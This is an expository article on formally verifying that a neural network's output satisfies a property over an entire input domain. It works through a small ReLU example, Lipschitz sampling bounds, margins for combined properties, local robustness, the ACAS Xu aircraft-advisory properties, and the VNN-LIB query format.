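# Neural network verification: checking that a network's output satisfies a property over a whole input domain

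## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network's output has a stated property at every input in a stated set, or to find an input in that set where the property fails. A program that attempts this is called a verifier, or checker, and it may return "unknown" if it does neither. The work draws on machine learning and on automated reasoning, the part of computer science concerned with programs that carry out proofs. Much of the interest comes from uses where a single wrong output can do serious harm. For example, in *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system meant to run aboard unmanned aircraft and advise whether to turn to avoid another aircraft.

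### The network as a function

A trained network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, the input vector x, and returns another list, the output vector f(x). In an image classifier, x holds the brightness of each pixel and f(x) holds one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

The network computes its output in layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function called the activation function. The most common activation function in the networks that people verify is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If W is a layer's table of weights and b is its list of biases, the first layer takes the input x and computes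 v₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), the second computes v₂ = ReLU(W₂v₁ + b₂), and so on to the output. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so the outputs can be negative.

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs on a collection of examples come close to the desired ones. Verification starts after training, when the weights are fixed, and does not depend on how they were chosen. The trained network is a long formula in which every number is known, so a proof about its outputs is conceivable. The formula is too long for anyone to find a proof by reading it, so the field relies on programs.

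Much of the field exploits the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the graph of f is made of flat pieces joined at their edges. A ReLU is active when its weighted sum is positive, in which case it outputs the sum, and inactive when the sum is negative, in which case it outputs zero. If every ReLU's state is fixed, no non-linear step remains, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. So f is linear over all the inputs that produce a given pattern of states, in the sense that its graph there is a straight line (for one input) or a flat plane (for two). The set of these inputs also has flat sides, because once the states in earlier layers are fixed, each ReLU's state is determined by one linear inequality on x. Where an input crosses one of those sides, a ReLU switches state and f changes slope without a jump. For example, the small network of the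 next section, f(x) = ReLU(2x+1) − ReLU(2x) + 0.75, has a graph made of three straight pieces.

### What a query contains

A verification query, the question given to a checker, has three parts: the network, the input domain (the set of inputs that matter) and the property that the output should have throughout that domain. *Learn NNV in 3 Minutes*, a beginner's guide, introduces these parts with a very simple query, which asks whether the output f(x) is positive for every x between −1 and 1.

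The aircraft networks are a less tidy example of a domain and a property. Their inputs describe the speed and course of the aircraft and of any nearby intruder, and their output is one of several advisories. One of these, "clear of conflict", means that the aircraft can keep its present course. Katz and colleagues proved that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. The domain here is every combination of inputs that puts the intruder beyond a certain distance, and the property is that the network outputs "clear of conflict". They also proved that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. This is a new query, with a different domain and the opposite property.

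People have to specify both the domain and the property in a form that can be checked by calculation. For example, "the aircraft avoids collisions" must be translated into a condition on numbers, because it concerns two aircraft in the air and the network only issues advice. For image classifiers, a standard choice of domain is every image within a small distance of one given image, and the property is that the classifier gives all of them the same class. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes this property, called local robustness, as the most widely studied in the field.

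### Testing and proof

Running a network on an input shows whether a property holds for that input only. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that validation has traditionally consisted largely of running the network on many inputs and checking the results. Suppose f is positive at a thousand evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. It could still fall below zero between two neighbouring points, and testing any finite number of extra points can't rule this out unless the tester knows something more about the shape of f.

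Computers store numbers to limited precision, so a network has finitely many possible inputs, but there can still be far too many to test one by one. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible levels for each pixel, can take about 10^1888 different forms.

A better defence of testing is statistical. If a million inputs drawn at random produce no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million inputs *drawn in the same way* would fail. That is enough for many purposes, but not when a rare failure has very serious consequences or when the inputs in use come from a different distribution than the test inputs. It also gives little assurance against someone deliberately looking for failures, because a person who wants to fool an image classifier does not draw images at random.

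Verification checks a property over the whole input domain, whereas testing checks it only on a sample of inputs. A proof that f(x) is positive on [−1, 1] covers every point in that interval but gives no information about x = 1.01. Testing can still refute the property, because a single failing input is a counterexample.

Neural network verification is easy to confuse with measuring test accuracy and with proving properties of ordinary software. Test accuracy is the share of a finite set of labelled examples that a network gets right. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues complain in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) that this measure encourages behaviour that is good on average. Proofs about ordinary software concern program code, not the weights of a trained network. This is also true of proofs written by language models, such as Claude's proofs of security properties in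 the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes.

### Why infinitely many inputs need not mean infinite work

The tester did not know that f is piecewise linear. On a straight segment, f reaches its lowest value at one of the two ends, so evaluating f at both ends shows whether it is positive at every point of the segment. In one dimension, verifying that f is positive therefore only requires finding where the segments begin and end and evaluating f there.

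With more inputs, the pieces are many-sided regions with too many corners to check, but each piece can still be checked as a whole. An input is a counterexample in a given piece if it satisfies three sets of linear inequalities: those that define the domain, those that define the piece, and those that hold when the property fails. (This requires a domain and property that can be expressed as linear inequalities, as ranges for each input and comparisons between output scores can.) Deciding whether these inequalities have a solution is a routine linear programming problem, which the simplex method has long solved efficiently. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds everywhere in the piece.

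A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive states, and so at most 2ⁿ linear pieces. Checking a property over infinitely many inputs therefore reduces to solving a finite number of linear problems.

The number of cases is finite but can be too large to check. Each of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues saw the number of cases explode in practice with solvers that go through them one by one, and judged that approach workable only for very small networks. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

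Verification is still possible because the worst case often does not occur. Over a limited domain, many ReLUs never change state, and others do not matter for the property being checked. In experiments by Katz and colleagues, the solver could ignore or discard enough ReLUs to shrink the search by a factor of ten or more, and it only occasionally had to guess a ReLU's state. A verifier can also handle many pieces together by computing bounds on the output that hold throughout a region. If the lower bound on f is above zero, then f is positive throughout the region, however many pieces the region contains.

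These limits matter even more for curved activation functions, such as the logistic sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. A network built from these has no linear pieces to count, so the 2ⁿ argument does not apply. Vorobyov and Ilyushin consider the exact problem at least as hard for smooth activations as for ReLUs. Unsurprisingly, most early solvers for deep networks handled only ReLUs.

### Where the field came from

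The first attempts to verify neural networks date from the early 2000s, and Leofante and colleagues trace them mostly to avionics. They credit a 2001 paper by Zakrzewski with the first analytical method for guaranteeing a network's accuracy, though the paper did not give a checking algorithm. The 2016 blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* cites a 2003 survey which concluded that neural networks did not fit the existing ways of developing and certifying software.

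Automated verification of neural networks is usually traced to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. They checked that a network's output stays between two limits as long as every input stays within its own prescribed range. To do this, they replaced the network with a coarser approximation in linear arithmetic, built so that if the approximation was safe, the real network was safe too. The approximation could fail the check even when the real network was safe, so the solver could return a counterexample that didn't apply to the real network. In that case, the method refined the approximation and tried again. Pulina and Tacchella also used counterexamples to correct the network. Their method worked for networks with tens of activation functions, and this remained a small line of research for some years. A 2016 blog post that discusses the paper calls it the first relevant one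 its author found in the software verification literature.

Interest in verification grew because Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that a very small, carefully chosen change to an image can make a network misclassify it, even if the network classified the original correctly. Inputs changed in this way are called adversarial examples. Researchers proposed defences, and others then broke many of them with attacks adapted to each defence. *Learn NNV in 3 Minutes* gives this contest as the motive for wanting guarantees. Trying every known attack on a network is still a form of testing, whereas a proof of local robustness also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided they stay within the stated distance of the original input.

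Several solvers for deep networks followed in 2017. Reluplex, the best known, extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs directly. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs them, and considers the ReLU's two states separately only when repairs are not enough. According to the Reluplex paper, earlier dedicated tools handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, while each of its 45 aircraft networks had 300 ReLUs. Leofante and colleagues give 1,800, apparently by counting 300 for each of the six hidden layers. Rüdiger Ehlers combined a solver for true-or-false logic with an integer programming engine and handled a network of 1,341 nodes. Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake used mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. It suits ReLUs because each is either on or off. Xiaowei Huang and colleagues checked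 local robustness on an image network with about 1.25 million parameters. This figure is not directly comparable with the others because it counts weights, and a single neuron can have hundreds.

Newer methods have replaced these systems, although people still build on them. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The dominant method in 2026 is bound propagation, which computes limits like those described above layer by layer, usually on graphics processors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran it on a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs, where the obstacle was processor memory. Computing limits for a network of that size is much easier than answering a hard query about it.

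## A one-dimensional example worked in full

Zhongkui Ma's tutorial *Learn NNV in 3 Minutes* does not specify the f that is to be positive on [−1, 1]. Here is a network small enough to solve by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x) + 0.75

The network has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. The hidden neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(2x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(2x), and the output is y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.75. Because the output neuron subtracts h₂ and has no ReLU, we can't immediately rule out a negative output.

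| x | 2x + 1 | ReLU(2x + 1) | 2x | ReLU(2x) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |

All seven outputs are positive, but the query also covers the points in between.

### The exact solution

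The slope of f can change only where a ReLU's weighted sum is zero. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, give the location for a neuron in the first hidden layer as minus its bias divided by its weight. For the two neurons here, that is −1/2 = −0.5 and 0/2 = 0. These two breakpoints cut the domain into three segments:

- From −1 to −0.5, both neurons are inactive and f(x) = 0.75.
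- From −0.5 to 0, only the first is active and f(x) = 2x + 1.75.
- From 0 to 1, both are active. The two 2x terms cancel and f(x) = 1.75.

The minimum of f over the domain lies at an end of one of these segments. The values at −1, −0.5, 0 and 1 are 0.75, 0.75, 1.75 and 1.75, so the minimum is 0.75 and the property holds. Verifiers usually work with a margin, a number computed from the output that is positive exactly when the property holds. In this query the margin is f(x), so the smallest margin over the domain is 0.75.

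The two ReLUs have four possible activation patterns, but only three occur. The first neuron is inactive only when x is below −0.5, and the second is active only when x is above 0, so the second is never active while the first is inactive. In general, a network with one input and one hidden layer of n ReLUs has at most n breakpoints and n + 1 segments, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible patterns when n is large.

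Extra layers can add breakpoints, because a later neuron can switch state several times as x moves along the line, but the count tends to stay manageable. Kogan and colleagues proved that very wide networks with random weights have an expected number of segments close to their total number of hidden neurons, though trained networks may differ. The ExactLine algorithm, from Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), finds the segments of a trained network along any straight line through its input space. It cuts the line wherever a first-layer ReLU switches, follows each piece into the second layer, cuts again, and continues to the output. It often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Each run covers only one line, and most networks have many inputs that can vary at the same time.

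We can also prove that f is positive without using breakpoints. Since 2x + 1 is always larger than 2x, and ReLU never decreases as its input grows, ReLU(2x + 1) is at least ReLU(2x). So f(x) is at least 0.75 for every real number x. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) use pairs of ReLUs like this, with the same weighted input but different biases, to build networks for which they know the right answer in advance. The same proof works for any number of pairs. A checker can still struggle with such a network if it bounds the two ReLUs in a pair separately and so ignores the fact that they share an input.

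### Why sampling proves nothing

A slight change to f makes the property false. Let T be a narrow tent function that is zero except between −0.76 and −0.75, where it rises linearly to 1 at −0.755 and then falls linearly back to zero. Define g(x) = f(x) − T(x). Since f is 0.75 on that interval, g falls to −0.25 at the tent's centre. It is negative wherever T exceeds 0.75, which is within 0.00125 of the centre, on an interval of width 0.0025.

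Nothing about g disqualifies it as a neural network. Three more hidden neurons produce the tent:

T(x) = 200 ReLU(x + 0.76) − 400 ReLU(x + 0.755) + 200 ReLU(x + 0.75)

Suppose a tester evaluates g at 41 points from −1 to 1, spaced 0.05 apart. The closest point to the dip is −0.75, at the foot of the tent, where T is zero. All 41 outputs are therefore identical to those of f. No argument that uses only these numbers can prove that f is positive, because the same argument would prove it for g.

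Random points do a little better. Each has a probability of 0.0025/2 = 0.00125 of landing where g is negative, so 1,000 of them all miss with probability (1 − 0.00125)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.29. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5 per cent takes about 2,400 points. Finding a tent half as wide would take about twice as many, and the tester does not know how wide the tent is or whether there is one.

A failure on 0.125% of the domain can still matter if the inputs in use are not drawn at random. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applies the same formula, (1 − r)ᴺ for the probability that N random tests all miss a failure with frequency r, to game simulators written by language models. Random play seldom reaches a rare rule, so random tests can easily miss an error in it. A planner that uses the simulator to choose moves may then favour the faulty region because the error makes moves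 there look good.

The exact method evaluates g at its two endpoints and at its breakpoints, −0.76, −0.755, −0.75, −0.5 and 0, which follow from the weights and biases. The value at −0.755 is −0.25, so these seven evaluations settle a question on which 41 evenly spaced points fail and 1,000 random ones often fail. The exact method can find these points because it uses the weights, whereas the tester only runs the network. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that, for some networks with n on-or-off inputs, random testing needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with n to find a single wrong output. A test that inspects the weights can reject the same networks in a time that does not depend on n.

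*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows that trained networks can contain dips like the tent in g, although training does not usually aim for them and trained networks could reasonably be expected to be smoother. The team trained 26 small classifiers to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and right answers nearby, then attacked them with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly follows the slope of the network towards a failure. They kept 206 planted counterexamples that neither this search, with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, nor a second set of attacks could find. In two networks that they examined more closely, the counterexamples lay on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from a correctly classified input, although the inputs could move by 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

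Following the slope is not much help here, because g is flat on either side of the tent. The search has a direction to follow only if it starts inside the tent, which covers 0.5% of the domain.

Zhou and colleagues planted their dips deliberately, to catch verifiers that report false proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the competition used a benchmark of the same kind. Cases that nobody planted are more worrying, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found one when they ran ExactLine on one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, varying only the distance to an intruder in a head-on encounter. Along a stretch where the advice was otherwise "weak left", they found a region of "strong left" that did not appear in their plot of sampled points. A denser sample would have caught it, but, as they point out, nobody knows beforehand how dense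 the sample has to be.

### From samples to a proof

A limit on slope supplies the missing information. Suppose that f changes by at most L for each unit of x, in which case L is called a Lipschitz constant of f. Take a grid of points with spacing s that includes both ends of the domain. Every x lies within s/2 of some grid point, and over that distance f can fall by at most Ls/2. Therefore:

minimum of f ≥ smallest sampled value − Ls/2

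We can find L from the network's weights. The first neuron contributes a slope of 2 when active, the second contributes −2 when active, and an inactive neuron contributes nothing. The total slope always lies between −2 and 2, so we can take L = 2. The smallest value of f at five points spaced 0.5 apart is 0.75, so f is at least 0.75 − 2 × 0.5/2 = 0.25, and therefore positive, over the whole domain.

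In *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, Preciado (2026) uses this argument to certify that a dynamical system is stable, and works out how many points are enough. On a domain of width 2, a function with slope limit L and true minimum m needs at most as many points as the first whole number above 1 + L/m. For f, L = 2 and m = 0.75, so 1 + L/m is about 3.67 and four points are enough.

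A sharper version takes neighbouring samples two at a time. If f has values f(a) and f(b) at neighbouring points a and b, then between them it cannot fall below

(f(a) + f(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2

because it has to come down from one value and climb back to the other without exceeding the slope limit. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, build a verifier on this formula. The idea is older than the field: *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) credits it to papers by Piyavskii and Shubert from 1972.

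With the sharper formula, three points are enough for f, because the check can stop as soon as the lower bound is above zero everywhere. The bound is (0.75 + 1.75)/2 − 1 = 0.25 between −1 and 0, and 0.75 between 0 and 1. If it continued, the algorithm of Ruan and colleagues, which always samples where the current bound is lowest, would next evaluate f at x = −0.75. The output there is 0.75, which raises the guaranteed minimum from 0.25 to 0.5.

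This argument correctly fails for g, which is negative on a short interval within the tent. The tent's sides have a slope of 200, so L = 200 for g, and the same five points guarantee only that g is at least 0.75 − 50 = −49.25. The 41-point grid gives −4.25. Neither bound proves the property. A grid of 268 points would be fine enough to prove it for a function with L = 200 and a true minimum of 0.75, but on g one of those points must fall on a side of the tent. The smallest sampled value drops to about 0.19 and the bound is about −0.56. None of the 268 points is a counterexample, so the right answer is "unknown". A grid with spacing below 0.0025 must have a point in the negative interval, and that point is a counterexample.

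This argument requires L to be a true upper limit, so estimating L from the samples is risky. To save time, Ruan and colleagues suggest multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a safety factor greater than 1. They argue that the estimate ends up above the true constant as the samples accumulate, but a real run stops after finitely many samples. Applied to the 41 values of g, the rule gives a steepest slope of 2, the same as for f, and any safety factor below 15 then leads to the false conclusion that g is positive. Preciado instead computes L from the coefficients of the function, so the guarantee holds even if the samples miss a steep section.

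A safe L can still be much larger than necessary. One common shortcut multiplies the operator norms of the layers, which measure the size of their weights. For f this gives 2√2 × √2 = 4, twice the true value. With this L, the basic grid argument with five points guarantees a lower bound of only −0.25, and proving the property takes seven points. Some designers avoid the problem by building networks whose Lipschitz constant is 1 from the start. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) includes 18 such networks among its test cases. A single evaluation at the centre of the domain bounds the output of such a network everywhere. On [−1, 1], for example, an output above 1 at x = 0 would prove that the network is positive throughout.

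Even with a perfect L, the grid argument cannot prove some true statements. For example, f(x) is at least 0.75 on the whole domain, and the exact method proves this with four evaluations. On a grid that includes the endpoints, the smallest sampled value is 0.75, and the grid argument always subtracts something from it, so no finite grid can prove the bound. The method is sound, because anything it proves is true, but it is not complete, because it may never settle a true statement however fine the grid. Properties that hold by a wide margin are much easier to prove this way than those that barely hold.

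Listing the pieces and sampling on a uniform grid both become impractical when a network has many inputs. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can vary. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this about their own grid search in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. To prove a property of a large network, a checker still needs either a finite description of the function that it can examine in full, like the three segments of f, or a guaranteed bound, like the one from five samples and a slope limit. Refuting the property still takes a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once, as with g at x = −0.755.

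## The general problem of domain, network, property and answer

The question about f on [−1, 1] has the same form as a question about a network with thousands of inputs. Let X be the input domain and let φ be a condition that is true or false of each output vector. The network has the property on X if:

for every x in X, φ(f(x)) is true.

In the running example, X is [−1, 1] and φ(y) is the condition y > 0. Liu and colleagues write the same definition with sets: if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y, the set of acceptable outputs. Here Y is the set of positive numbers. The definition covers output properties, which depend only on f(x) for any x in X. For a relation such as "f(x) is at least x", φ has to take x as well.

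### Two equivalent forms

If it is false that every x in X satisfies φ, then some x in X violates it. The definition is therefore equivalent to:

no x in X makes φ(f(x)) false.

In this form, a proof is a search that covers the whole domain and finds no counterexample. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) stress in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that the checker must show that no counterexample can exist, and that failing to find one is not enough.

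The other equivalent form uses the margin. If s(f(x)) is the margin at x, the property holds if and only if:

the minimum of s(f(x)) over X is positive.

If the minimum is positive, so is every other value. Conversely, if every value is positive, so is the minimum, because it is one of those values. This second step assumes that a minimum exists. Some functions have no minimum on some domains, but a continuous function has one on a domain that is bounded and closed (it includes its own boundary). Networks made of weighted sums and ReLUs are continuous, and so are the margins in this section.

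On the half-open interval (−0.5, 1], f(x) > 0.75 holds at every point, because 2x + 1.75 exceeds 0.75 whenever x is above −0.5. But the margin f(x) − 0.75 gets arbitrarily close to zero near −0.5 without reaching it, so it has no minimum, and its best lower bound is zero, which is not positive. If we include −0.5, the minimum exists and equals zero, and −0.5 is a counterexample. A minimum can also fail to exist on an unbounded domain when the activation function is curved. For example, the logistic sigmoid is positive for every real number but has no smallest value.

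The margin has a minimum on a closed and bounded domain, so if it is positive at every point, it is at least some fixed positive amount across the whole domain. A method that only approximates the margin can therefore prove the property if it is accurate enough.

### "Positive", "at least zero" and the empty domain

Some authors require the margin to be at least zero, rather than strictly positive. In the lecture notes *Verification*, Wong (2022) writes a property as cᵀf(x) ≥ 0, where cᵀf(x) is a weighted sum of the outputs. The two requirements differ only when the minimum margin is exactly zero. On [−1, 1], for example, f(x) ≥ 0.75 is true but f(x) > 0.75 is false, and every point from −1 to −0.5 is a counterexample. The "at least" version is harder to prove with approximate methods such as the grid argument, because a true property may leave no room for error.

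The choice also affects how a checker describes a violation. A violation of f(x) > 0 is f(x) ≤ 0, which includes the boundary, whereas a violation of f(x) ≥ 0 is the strict inequality f(x) < 0. Linear programming normally works with inequalities that include the boundary, so the strict property is more convenient to check. One translation tool, described in DNNV's *Property Reduction*, turns "less than b" into "at most b′", where b′ is the largest number below b that the computer can represent. For a classifier, the strict version also counts a tie between the right class and a wrong one as a violation.

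If the domain X is empty, every property holds, because X contains no counterexample. A mistake in the bounds can therefore produce a misleading result. If a user types x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1 by accident, a checker can correctly report that f is positive throughout the domain, or that f is negative throughout. Checking the opposite property as well is an easy safeguard, because both can hold only if the domain is empty.

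### Building properties from inequalities

The simplest output property is one linear inequality, such as c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ > b. Its margin is the left side minus the right side. Larger properties combine inequalities with "and" and "or", and Bunel and colleagues give a rule for computing the margin in each case.

A conjunction ("and") holds when all its margins are positive, so its margin is the smallest of them. For example, "f(x) lies between 0 and 2" has the two margins f(x) and 2 − f(x). Over [−1, 1] their minimums are 0.75 and 0.25, so the combined margin has a minimum of 0.25 and the property holds. A user can also check the two parts as separate queries, since a conjunction holds throughout the domain exactly when each part does.

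A disjunction ("or") holds when at least one margin is positive, so its margin is the largest of them. The checker has to consider the parts together at each input, because different inputs may satisfy different parts. For example, the property "f(x) is below 1.5 or above 1" holds for any value of f(x). But the first part fails at x = 0, where f is 1.75, and the second fails at x = −1, where f is 0.75. Separate checks would therefore find that both parts fail, with minimum margins of −0.25 each, even though the combined margin, max(1.5 − f(x), f(x) − 1), never falls below 0.25.

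If-then properties about outputs are disjunctions in disguise. DroNet, a network for steering a drone, takes an image of 200 by 200 pixels and outputs a steering angle S and a probability P of collision. In DNNV's example, S must stay within 5 degrees of zero if P is at most 0.1. This is the same as "P is above 0.1, or S is between −5 and 5". Apart from the exact limits of 5 degrees, the property holds when the following margin is positive:

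max(P − 0.1, min(S + 5, 5 − S))

Since this formula compares a probability with an angle, the size of the result means little, but its sign still shows whether the property holds. Even when the units are consistent, the size of the margin depends on how the formula is written, because multiplying the formula by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing the property.

The domain can also contain an "or". If it consists of two separate regions, a user can check each region in a separate query, and the property holds if both proofs succeed.

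### Local robustness

Local robustness fits this pattern. Katz and colleagues measure the distance δ from the given input x₀ by the largest change in any single coordinate, so the domain is a box in which each pixel, for instance, can vary by up to δ independently of the others. The property is a conjunction of inequalities, one for each rival class.

Suppose that a classifier with classes A, B and C assigns x₀ to class A, and that the box around x₀ also contains the inputs x₁ and x₂. With invented scores:

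| Input | A | B | C | A − B | A − C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| x₁ | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| x₂ | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The margin is the smaller of the two differences. At x₂ it is negative because C has the highest score, so x₂ is a counterexample and the classifier is not robust on this box. A smaller box might exclude x₂, but the positive margins at x₀ and x₁ would still not prove robustness there, because the box would contain many other inputs.

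The columns for A and B also show why the margin uses differences between scores. Over these three inputs, A's lowest score is 2.0 and B's highest is 2.2, so these two limits alone do not rule out B scoring higher than A. But A scores higher than B at all three inputs, because A's lowest score and B's highest occur at different inputs.

Robustness does not always imply that the classifier is right. Katz and colleagues compare the network's answer at each input with its answer at x₀, so a network that mistakes a cat for a dog can still be robust around that picture. Zhou and colleagues compare the answer at each input with the true label instead, so a network that misclassifies x₀ is not robust there, and x₀ itself is the counterexample. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies x₀ correctly.

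Each query tests one distance, but repeated queries can narrow down the largest safe distance. A network that is robust at distance δ is also robust at every smaller distance, because the smaller boxes lie inside the larger one. A user can therefore start with a distance that the checker has proved safe and a larger one at which it has found a counterexample, then repeatedly halve the interval between them. For one input to an aircraft network, Katz and colleagues found that the limit lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

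### Reducing a property to one number

A few extra layers can compute the margin inside the network, so a checker can use the same procedure for different kinds of property. Bunel and colleagues use a standard form in which the extended network has a single output, and the property holds if that output is positive throughout the domain.

For one inequality, the extra layer is a single neuron without a ReLU. Its weights are the coefficients of the inequality and its bias is −b. For "and" and "or" the network has to compute minimums and maximums, which ReLUs can do exactly:

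max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p)

min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q)

If q is larger than p, the first formula adds the difference and gives q. Otherwise the ReLU outputs zero and the formula gives p. The second formula works the same way.

For the three-class example, p is A − B and q is A − C, so p − q is C − B and the margin is:

(A − B) − ReLU(C − B)

At x₂ this gives 0.9 − ReLU(1.2) = −0.3, as in the table. The whole specification requires one extra ReLU. Combining k margins requires k − 1 extra ReLUs, so a classifier with 1,000 classes, which has 999 margins, needs 998.

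DNNV uses a different construction, which starts from the violation. DroNet can violate its property by steering too far in either direction while P is at most 0.1, so DNNV creates two queries. For the negative direction, and leaving aside the exact limit, the added layers compute:

ReLU(S + 5) + ReLU(P − 0.1)

Each term is zero when its part of the violation is present, so the sum is zero at a violation and positive everywhere else. For a yes-or-no answer, this works just as well as a margin built from maximums and minimums. But the sum can never be negative, so unlike the margin, it doesn't show how serious a violation is.

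This new form doesn't make the problem easier to solve. It keeps all the original ReLUs, and Bunel and colleagues point out that the problem is still NP-hard. But a developer can write one procedure, for checking that one number stays positive, and apply it to any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs. The developer also doesn't have to break a complicated property into many queries, which is what Katz and colleagues had done.

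### The aircraft networks as a specification

The ACAS Xu networks show what a specification looks like for a system designed for practical use. The original system looked up its advice in a table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which worried its developers because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. The table was replaced by an array of 45 networks that used less than 3 megabytes, with one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

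Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The *lowest* score determines the advice, unlike in most classifiers.

Katz and colleagues define ten properties, φ₁ to φ₁₀. The first two have the same domain, in which the intruder is distant and much slower:

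- the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, or about 17 kilometres;
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second;
- the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second.

These inequalities alone do not bound the domain, because they set no upper limit on the distance or on the aircraft's own speed. Those limits have to come from the range of inputs that the networks are meant to cover. In φ₇, which covers almost any encounter, the distance goes up to 60,760 feet and the speeds up to 1,200 feet per second.

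Property φ₁ is a single inequality requiring the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500. Its margin is 1,500 minus that score, and the property holds when the margin is at least zero. Lower scores are better here, so φ₁ limits how badly "clear of conflict", the advice to carry on, can score.

Property φ₂ is a disjunction. "Clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five options. So at every input in the domain, at least one of the other four scores has to be higher. If y₁ is the score for "clear of conflict", the margin is:

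max(y₂ − y₁, y₃ − y₁, y₄ − y₁, y₅ − y₁)

The advisory that beats it may differ from input to input. By contrast, φ₅ requires "strong right" to have the lowest score when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. This is a conjunction of four inequalities, as in local robustness, but over a domain that the designers chose for its meaning.

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* uses extra layers in this way. The MathWorks function checks only whether one class always has the highest score. The example therefore reverses the sign of every score, which turns φ₁ into "the score is at least −1,500". It then adds a layer whose two outputs are the score plus 1,500 and a constant zero. If the first output is always larger, φ₁ holds. For φ₂, the added layers compute the maximum of four scores with the ReLU formula above.

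A property can be stated precisely and still be the wrong one to check. Katz and colleagues found that φ₂ fails for 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may prefer a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexamples were real, but the property seems to have been wrong. Different sources can also use the same name for different queries. In φ₄, Katz and colleagues let the intruder fly at 700 to 800 feet per second, whereas MathWorks gives a range of 0 to 400. These domains do not overlap, so a proof on one gives no information about the other.

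### Writing the query down

VNN-LIB is the field's standard format for queries. The network itself is in a separate file, usually in ONNX, a common format for storing trained networks. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the query about f looks like this, after an opening line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
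(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

The first three lines declare a network with one input number and one output number. The word `real` lets the checker treat these as exact real numbers. Indices start at zero, so X[0] is the first and only input. The comparison symbol comes first, so `(>= X[0] -1.0)` means that X[0] is at least −1.

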